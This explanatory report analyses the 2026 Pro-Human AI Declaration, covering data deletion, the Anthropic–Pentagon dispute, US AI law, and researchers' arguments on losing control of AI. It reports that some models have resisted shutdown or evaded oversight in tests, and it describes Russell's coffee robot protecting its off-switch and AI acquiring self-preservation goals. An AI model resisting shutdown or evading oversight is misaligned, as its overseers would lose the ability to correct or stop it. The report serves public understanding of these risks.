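Article 17 of the GDPR already gives people a right to have their data erased, and California's Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right, according to *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026). The European right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, but the declaration has none. A politician could therefore use the declaration to demand that developers remove accurate reports of a conviction from their training sets, which would be hard to reconcile with the Liberty principle.

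In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a trained model can contain personal data. A model is not anonymous if people could extract someone's data by means they are reasonably likely to use, and regulators have to judge this case by case. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, the board says regulators may fine it or order it to erase part of the training set. If partial erasure is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole set or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. The declaration has no such sanctions for misuse of data.

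The EDPB concedes in its July 2026 guidelines, still a draft for public consultation, that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. For especially sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, it expects developers to filter the data out before collection, delete any they still collect and stop the model from revealing it. Unlearning could replace output filters or retraining if it ever guaranteed deletion. The draft also repeats a limit in the GDPR that could affect many requests. A developer that doesn't need to identify the people in its data does not have to do so just to honour their rights. The woman might therefore have to supply more personal information to get any deleted.

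*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a Privacy World commentary for lawyers, welcomed the regulators' candour about these limits but complained that their requirements did not always take account of them. The same complaint applies to the declaration, which asks for deletion without acknowledging how difficult it is.

The European rules may soon become looser. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a hostile account by a privacy campaign group, the EU's member states backed a change to the GDPR in October 2026 that would open "massive loopholes for AI". The change does not appear to have taken effect, since Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which introduces a law professor's paper on training data, still referred in November to what the EU's reform package "would change". Meanwhile, regulators are continuing to apply the existing law. On 4 December, Ireland's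 Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in talks with global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

### What the text leaves out

Besides autonomous weapons, the principles omit six other subjects that often come up in arguments about AI. Signers have raised some of these, though mostly without criticising the declaration for omitting them.

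- Copyright. In a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute asks lawmakers to support copyright and other intellectual property protections. Ekō's petition points out that companies built AI on "our collective human knowledge and creativity", but asks for no payment to authors. The Future of Life Institute has since become involved in the question, and reported in November 2026 that it had filed a brief in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.
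- Collective bargaining. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wants broader opportunities for it, along with stronger labour rights. The principles mention work only once, as something that AI should not transform without democratic support.
- Data centres and energy. Ekō blames AI for rising energy bills. The issue was already live at the launch: the newsletter in which FLI presented the declaration, Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centres.
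- Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Neither the AFL-CIO Tech Institute nor Ekō raises them. They create an obvious difficulty for Off-Switch and for the right to delete data, because a developer cannot shut down or alter copies on other people's computers.
- Other countries. The principles do not mention any country, or explain what should happen if one prohibits superintelligence and another does not. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Aguirre argued for international cooperation. He also co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has a programme for working with countries other than the United States and China.
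- An enforcing agency. The signers want independent overseers with the power to prohibit AI systems, and they compare chatbots to drugs, which in the United States need approval from a federal agency. They do not say whether an existing agency should do this work or whether governments should create a new one. Injured people could enforce the liability principles through ordinary lawsuits, but somebody would still have to set the safety standards, check the tests and decide which highly autonomous systems a company may build.

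## The launch during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

FLI published the declaration during a public dispute over who controls military AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 4 March 2026, the day of the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designating it a supply chain risk. The coalition had met to ratify the declaration's text five weeks earlier, so the declaration was not a response to the dispute.

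### From contract talks to a blacklisting

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she treated nearly all the facts in this account as undisputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

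In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic objected to Claude choosing human targets because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough. It did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

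Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions if it refused. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

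Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

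OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours. The contract included safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted their strength, and by 5 March OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI also objected to Anthropic's designation.

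Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating in private. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in the memo that justified the designation. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei a message about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on 9 March. The courts have reached opposite conclusions.

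In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in late March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her ruling covers the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

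The second designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Both judges in the majority had stressed AI's unpredictability at the hearing in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry would apply to any supplier, and in the California case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models.

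On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the 2018 law covers, but the wider ban is blocked.

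### US AI law in March 2026

When FLI published the declaration, the United States had no general federal statute on AI. Congress had passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. Ordinary laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products also applied to AI companies. But no federal statute required a developer to test a powerful model before releasing it or to report a serious accident.

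Several states had passed laws of their own. These were among the most important:

| State law | Status in early March 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California, companion chatbot law | In force since January | Chatbot operators tell users who could be misled that they are talking to AI, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide |
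| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January | Nobody may build AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully |
| Colorado, Artificial Intelligence Act | Due to start in June 2026 | Companies take care to prevent discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

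The Trump administration wanted to replace this patchwork with a single, light federal standard. That would require preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and directed officials to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, a deadline that fell one week after the declaration's launch.

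The order did not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. The administration needed a court or Congress to override state laws, and Congress had been unwilling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### What the dispute showed about the gap

"All lawful uses" excludes only what the law prohibits, and no federal statute prohibited autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The Constitution limits government searches, yet federal agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Because the law set so few limits, Anthropic was trying to add some by contract.

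Several signers and reporters saw the dispute as evidence of a wider failure to regulate AI. PauseAI, a campaign group that signed the declaration, argued in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that a race to the bottom was "no longer theoretical". Nguyen included the dispute in her report on the declaration, and Aguirre told her that, with the government backing AI companies, "the only thing that's a real threat are other companies". OpenAI's contract fits his description, since OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic on the day Anthropic lost the government's business.

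Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, said legislation was lacking because her colleagues do not understand AI and are afraid of the political money behind it. The technology writer Molly White, who quoted the remarks, noted that Slotkin had herself received $10 million in support from cryptocurrency groups in 2024.

Stuart Russell, another signer, often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) repeated the joke but added that it was less true since California passed its law on frontier AI. Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when Trump signed the December order, thinks a federal regulator would create long approval queues for new models and handicap the United States against China.

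The dispute is good evidence that competition makes it hard for one company to maintain limits on its own. It is weaker evidence for a general AI statute. The European Union's statute exempts military and national security uses. None of the state laws in the table would have helped either, because a state cannot tell the Pentagon which weapons to use. Congress would have had to legislate specifically on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance.

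### The declaration's silence on autonomous weapons and surveillance

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not fill this gap. Its No Reckless Architectures principle rules out AI designed to control weapons of mass destruction, a term that normally covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not armed drones that select their own targets.

The omission is surprising because FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and one of its Asilomar principles called for avoiding an arms race in them. According to Joe Allen, the guests in New Orleans also agreed that AI alone should not run such weapons. They may have agreed on this in conversation without anyone adding it to the draft, or the drafters may have thought the general principles on human control already covered it.

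Those general principles leave it unclear whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Under Human Control Is Non-Negotiable, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, and a general who sends out a drone to find its own targets has made that choice. Meaningful Human Control is stricter because it requires that people be able to override the system. Nobody can override a drone after an enemy has jammed its radio link, which is also when full autonomy would be most useful to an army. On this reading the declaration rules out many autonomous weapons, but a government that wanted them could easily rely on the first principle instead.

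At the time, a clear principle against fully autonomous AI weapons would have required the military to give up mainly a plan rather than a working system. Such weapons were not yet in use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, although the Pentagon was already using AI in many other parts of its operations. Platformer reported that Claude had helped analyse data for strikes on Iran.

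None of the 33 principles mentions government surveillance. The most relevant is Liberty, which mass surveillance could violate by deterring people from speaking or protesting. But an intelligence agency could respond that it only analyses records and doesn't stop anyone from protesting. The Trustworthiness principle requires AI to be free of "authoritarian interests", but few governments would describe their own interests as authoritarian.

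The right to deletion in Data Rights and Privacy has no exception for the police or intelligence services, so read literally it would allow a suspect to erase the evidence in a criminal investigation. It was probably meant to apply to companies, as most of the declaration appears to be.

### Which humans should be able to override AI?

The declaration calls for humans to have the authority to override AI systems but does not specify which humans. Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted humans in control. They disagreed over whether a company could forbid uses that the government considered lawful, and both sides can find support in the text.

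Anthropic can point to Capability Honesty, which requires AI companies to describe their systems' limits accurately. The company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government then punished it partly for saying similar things in public. Developer Liability also supports Anthropic's position, because a developer that must pay for harm caused by inadequate safety controls needs some power to refuse uses it considers unsafe. A restriction on weapons that fire without a human decision also serves the purpose of the declaration's first theme, whoever imposes it.

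The Pentagon can point to Independent Oversight, which rejects "industry self-regulation", because a company's usage policy is a form of self-regulation. Off-Switch requires that a system's operators be able to shut it down, and in this case the operator is the military. The preamble warns against power in unaccountable institutions, and voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

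In a disputed account, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. During an attack, such a call would make a private company part of the chain of command. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a company willing to leave has much less power over a war than one that insists on staying and approving each use.

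Some of the groups involved in the declaration took Anthropic's side in court. The American Federation of Teachers, which signed, is among the outside parties listed in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The ACLU and Omidyar Network, which sent people to New Orleans but did not sign, also supported Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief for the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A group could accept that argument and still want elected officials, rather than Anthropic, to set the limits on how the military uses AI.

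The principle that fits the dispute best, Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions, favours neither side. It requires that decisions about AI's role in society and civic life have democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". It may not have been written with weapons in mind, but if it applies to them, a law passed by Congress would be enough, while Anthropic's usage policy and Hegseth's order would not.

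## Why AI researchers signed

The computer scientists who signed the declaration worry that nobody will be able to override an AI system much more capable than its makers, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which humans should be able to. The scientists also think any company that slows down to check whether its systems can be overridden will fall behind its competitors.

Hardin's launch release does not quote Bengio or Russell, so the best guide to their reasons is what they had already written.

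### Why people might lose control

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, set out the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective, and the system looks for the best way to achieve it. The objective almost always leaves out something people care about. People notice and correct this mistake in a weak system, but a more capable system may have a reason to stop them, because it is less likely to achieve its objective if they alter it or switch it off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of death, the robot has a reason to protect its off-switch if it can work out that it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

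Russell and three colleagues put this into mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot plans an action worth U to its owner, and U may be negative. The robot doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. A sensible owner lets it continue only if U is positive, so the average results are:

- acting at once: E[U], the average value of the action
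- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)], the average after the owner has stopped every harmful action

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once yields 1 on average and waiting yields 5. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks its owner makes mistakes, it does better to ignore the switch. Russell concludes that developers should build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a large language model.

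Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the main danger is AI that acts on its own. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues argued that companies train AI to imitate people and to earn rewards, and that either method could give it goals nobody chose, including self-preservation. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. This proposal helps explain why, despite his worry about superintelligence, he signed a document with high hopes for AI tools.

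Some existing models have resisted shutdown or evaded oversight in tests, but those tests do not show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

Aguirre puts more weight on speed. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he says AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. A system that worked 50 times as fast as its supervisor would get through ten 40-hour weeks of work in one eight-hour shift, so the supervisor would have to rely on summaries, probably from another AI. Tegmark and three colleagues estimated in 2025 that weaker AI systems would successfully oversee much stronger ones about half the time in debates, and less than 15% of the time in three other games.

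The main strength of the control argument is that it doesn't require AI to be conscious or hostile. But it assumes that future systems will pursue objectives consistently, and that greater ability will help them more than it helps the people and software monitoring them. Neither assumption is certain, so the argument shows only that people could lose control.

### Why competition makes caution costly

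Suppose two equally advanced companies could each spend three extra months testing their next model. If both do, neither falls behind the other. If only one does, its rival spends those months winning customers and using its newer model to build the next one. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both test. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a rule binding both companies can solve but a promise by one company doesn't.

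Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. A month later, Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public share sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company says it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement and won't slow down alone. Its safety policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

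Many people inside the laboratories seem to want the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Anca Dragan, who co-authored *The Off-Switch Game* and now leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

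In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of hypocrisy, saying they had "two faces", one for the public and one for investors. A less personal explanation may be the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that sincerely feared self-improving AI might still build it if its rivals were doing so. Aguirre took more account of this the same day, when he demanded that Anthropic stop its drive for self-improvement and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

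### What a developer would have to do

The declaration's first theme has seven principles on control, and its second theme has one more, on societal lock-in. Most of them would change a developer's daily work as well as its plans for superintelligence.

Under "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", the developer would have to establish which decisions its system may make alone and make sure people had agreed to this. An AI agent that handles a firm's accounts might sort invoices by itself but need a person to approve payments. "Meaningful Human Control" means this person must also understand what they are approving. The developer would have to provide readable records of what the system did, and its customer would need enough staff to read them. An employee who has to approve 5,000 actions in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each. Complete understanding is not yet possible, because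 researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large model.

A developer can easily satisfy Off-Switch for one model on its own servers, but copies may be running in several companies' data centres, and agents may have started jobs elsewhere. The developer would need a register of copies, a way to withdraw access to all of them, and regular drills. It would also have to help customers prepare a fallback, because a hospital that cannot function without the system will hesitate to turn it off.

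No Reckless Architectures contains four prohibitions. To prevent self-replication, a developer would keep a model away from the files that hold its own parameters and stop it from renting servers. The developer would also refuse to connect the model to weapons of mass destruction, test it for resistance to shutdown, and withhold it if it resisted. The wording on shutdown has a loophole because it covers only what systems are "designed" to do. The researchers mostly fear behaviour that nobody designed, and a developer could say that its model had learned to resist shutdown in training. The fourth prohibition, on self-improvement, is discussed below.

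Independent Oversight would require developers to submit their plans to reviewers and get approval before building a system. It applies only to highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". Reviewers would also have to decide whether a system's controllability is obvious, because few developers would ask for a review if they could decide that themselves.

Capability Honesty would mean publishing unflattering test results along with the good ones. The principle requires companies to be "clear" as well as accurate, and Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard compliance is to judge. According to Zinner, the report put the acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.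 Anthropic's statement was literally true, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

"Avoid Societal Lock-In" would require developers to avoid steps that nobody can undo. One such step is publishing a powerful model's parameters, because people can keep the copies they download. Another is selling a government an AI system to run its benefits office and helping it dismiss everyone who knows how to do the work. Developers could have to show, before each major release, how they would withdraw the product. Aguirre and Tegmark see losing control of superintelligence as the extreme case, because later generations could not vote to reverse it.

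The remaining principle, No Superintelligence Race, would stop a developer from starting at all until two conditions had been met.

### The two conditions for ending the superintelligence ban

The conditions are a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI took both, with small changes, from its October 2025 statement.

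A regulator would first need to know which projects the ban covers. A chess program far better than any human is not superintelligent, because it can do only one thing. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre suggested keeping out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can't be sure before training how capable a model will be, so he also proposed limits on computing power, of about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. An inspector can check such limits, but better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power. The limits would therefore have to fall over time, and faster if AI was speeding up the development of better algorithms.

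Several bodies could report on the scientific consensus. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts write for governments, and the United Nations has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Neither can issue a permit, and the UN panel's mandate is "non-prescriptive". A legislature would have to name a body, decide how large a majority counts as broad, and choose which scientists to ask. Many of the scientists who know the most advanced models work for the companies that would profit from approval, but excluding them would mean relying on scientists with less access to the evidence.

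They would also have to agree on what "safely" means. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5%. Some respondents might accept that risk for the benefits. By comparison, aviation regulators generally require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

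Public buy-in is a separate hurdle because people often reject things that scientists consider safe. The Pew Research Center found in 2015 that 88% of scientists in a large American association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37% of US adults agreed. Opinion polls would be a poor test of buy-in because results can change with the wording of the question or the news. A legislative vote would be more stable and would fit the declaration's principle on democratic authority, but it would leave out people in other countries, who would share the risk.

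It is unclear whether scientists could ever reach such a consensus, because they cannot test a superintelligence without building one, which the ban forbids. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way around this in 2023. Developers would have to supply a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, and a simple program would check the proof. This works for precise requirements, such as never sending money without a password, but nobody has a precise definition of harm to humanity.

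The other route is to improve AI in small steps and show at each one that the controls still work. Researchers could learn a great deal this way, but the final system would always be more capable than any they had tested. Meeting the conditions is possible but could easily take decades. For a company that had to wait that long, they would differ little from an ordinary ban, despite what Russell says about the October statement.

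### Would AI-assisted research breach the declaration?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* bars AI systems designed so they can "autonomously self-improve". When the coalition ratified this wording in January 2026, readers could still take it as a warning about the future. By November, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Claude's share of the work had grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Fortune also reported that by September Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

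From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises these figures and their limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

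A doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in how the research gets done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery by adding only labour takes about nine times as much of it (3² = 9).

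Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then settles on a speed-up of roughly ten times because new discoveries keep getting harder. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra's estimate is very uncertain and would be lower if labour mattered more than experiments. If it is roughly right, a researcher gets ten days' work done in one day and has about a tenth as long to check each result.

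Anthropic's safety policy has two tests for automated research, as Zinner explains. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company meets the second if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely. On 9 November Anthropic said its newest model did not seem close to meeting the first test. The next day it said it had met the second, based on what it expected from future models.

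The first test is much closer to the declaration's wording. A company could double its pace while people approved every step, and an AI system could improve itself with no human involvement and make slow progress. Whether Anthropic's work breaches the principle therefore depends on the meaning of "autonomously self-improve":

| Possible meaning | Did Anthropic's work breach it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
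| AI helps in any way to build better AI | Yes |
| AI carries out whole research tasks for the next model, with people supervising | Probably, given the 26% figure |
| AI runs the full cycle and decides what to build, with no human approval | No, on the public evidence |
| A model rewrites its own parameters without approval | No, on the public evidence |

Under the broadest meaning, the declaration would condemn much of the industry's ordinary work, and the word "autonomously" would be redundant. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The narrowest meaning would leave out the main danger, because a model that builds a more capable successor has not changed itself.

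The third meaning is the most natural. Anthropic had not breached the principle in that sense by December 2026, but it may be heading towards a breach. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", and a regulator could treat such a plan as evidence of what the company was designing its systems to do.

FLI's later demands cover more than the principle does. On 28 September, its policy director urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done" (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Brakel did not restrict this to autonomous systems, so it could apply to the supervised work Claude was already doing, though limiting that work is weaker than forbidding it. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had made a similar appeal on behalf of other groups four days earlier.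 In November, Aguirre objected to AI systems that improve themselves or "build their own successors", so his objection does not depend on whether building a successor counts as "self"-improvement.

### Objections and replies

The vagueness of the terms is a serious problem, and METR's assessment shows that numbers alone will not solve it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of two, but METR had unusual access for 11 weeks and its estimates still fell on both sides of that number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

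FLI has in effect conceded that the details are missing. In August it became a partner in a research project on rules and controls for self-improving AI, with a grant of $875,000, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A legislature could begin with something easier to check than speed, such as requiring a named employee to approve every large training run and every change to a model's safety tests, and to record the reasons. Inspectors could tell whether a company had complied, although the rule would not settle what counts as self-improvement.

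A second difficulty is that rivals might carry on. Scientific American quotes a sceptic who doubted that even Elon Musk would slow down, let alone China. A US law would bind Musk's company, so foreign rivals are the harder problem, and opponents of a ban argue that it would give China the lead. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification so that China and the United States could one day make a deal. Verification would rely on the huge numbers of specialised chips needed to train an advanced model. Inspectors can count the chips, which could also be built to report how much computing they have done without revealing the model.

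This kind of verification works much better for a limit on computing power than for a ban on self-improvement. A chip can record how much work it did, but not whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. METR needed internal data, interviews and the company's cooperation to learn that about Anthropic. A government determined to cheat would provide none of these. Any early agreement with China would therefore probably have to cover computing power and leave self-improvement to national inspectors.

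Some researchers doubt the premise. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said AI companies were jumping on a self-improvement "hype train", and Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause just after filing confidentially to sell shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build in safe objectives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to keep control with familiar tools such as audits and fail-safes.

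The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't undermine Bengio's or Russell's arguments, because they had no shares to sell. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, also found that the acceleration was real. LeCun's point is stronger. But Russell's coffee robot has no desire to dominate either, so LeCun has to show that engineers can reliably specify safe objectives, which engineers have not yet done. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about hospitals and law firms, which adopt new tools slowly, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready.

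Critics can fairly say that the signers sometimes overstate how many experts agree with them. Aguirre said in November that "most experts" expect people to lose control if AI autonomously improves itself, but cited no survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That shows a great deal of concern, but not that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

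The software developer Jeremy Howard objects to the remedy. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that AI self-improvement should be open to as many people as possible, and that a leading laboratory that really wanted to slow progress would stop using its best model for its own research and let everyone else have it. The declaration's second theme also covers his worry about one company pulling ahead. But wider access would help only if people could control the systems they received, and Russell and Bengio doubt that anyone could.

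## Why religious and family groups signed

Religious and family groups share the researchers' fear of machines that nobody can control, but their arguments are mostly about products already on sale. They object to companies offering software as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, especially to children. The declaration's third theme and its ban on AI personhood match these concerns most closely.

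### Human dignity

Most of these signers start from human dignity, the idea that every person has worth regardless of intelligence, health or usefulness. Jews and Christians ground it in the Book of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image. If worth came from ability, a capable enough machine would be worth more than a patient with dementia. Someone who believes in human dignity can accept that a chatbot may be more patient than a mother and still deny that it could replace her.

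The Future of Life Institute's list of signers includes DZ Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, and at least five rabbis. The launch release quotes none of them, but Jewish writers often illustrate human uniqueness with a passage from the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law. It says that a king stamps many identical coins from one mould, whereas God stamps everyone from Adam's mould and no two people are the same. In this comparison, a chatbot that runs as a million identical copies is more like the coins than the people.

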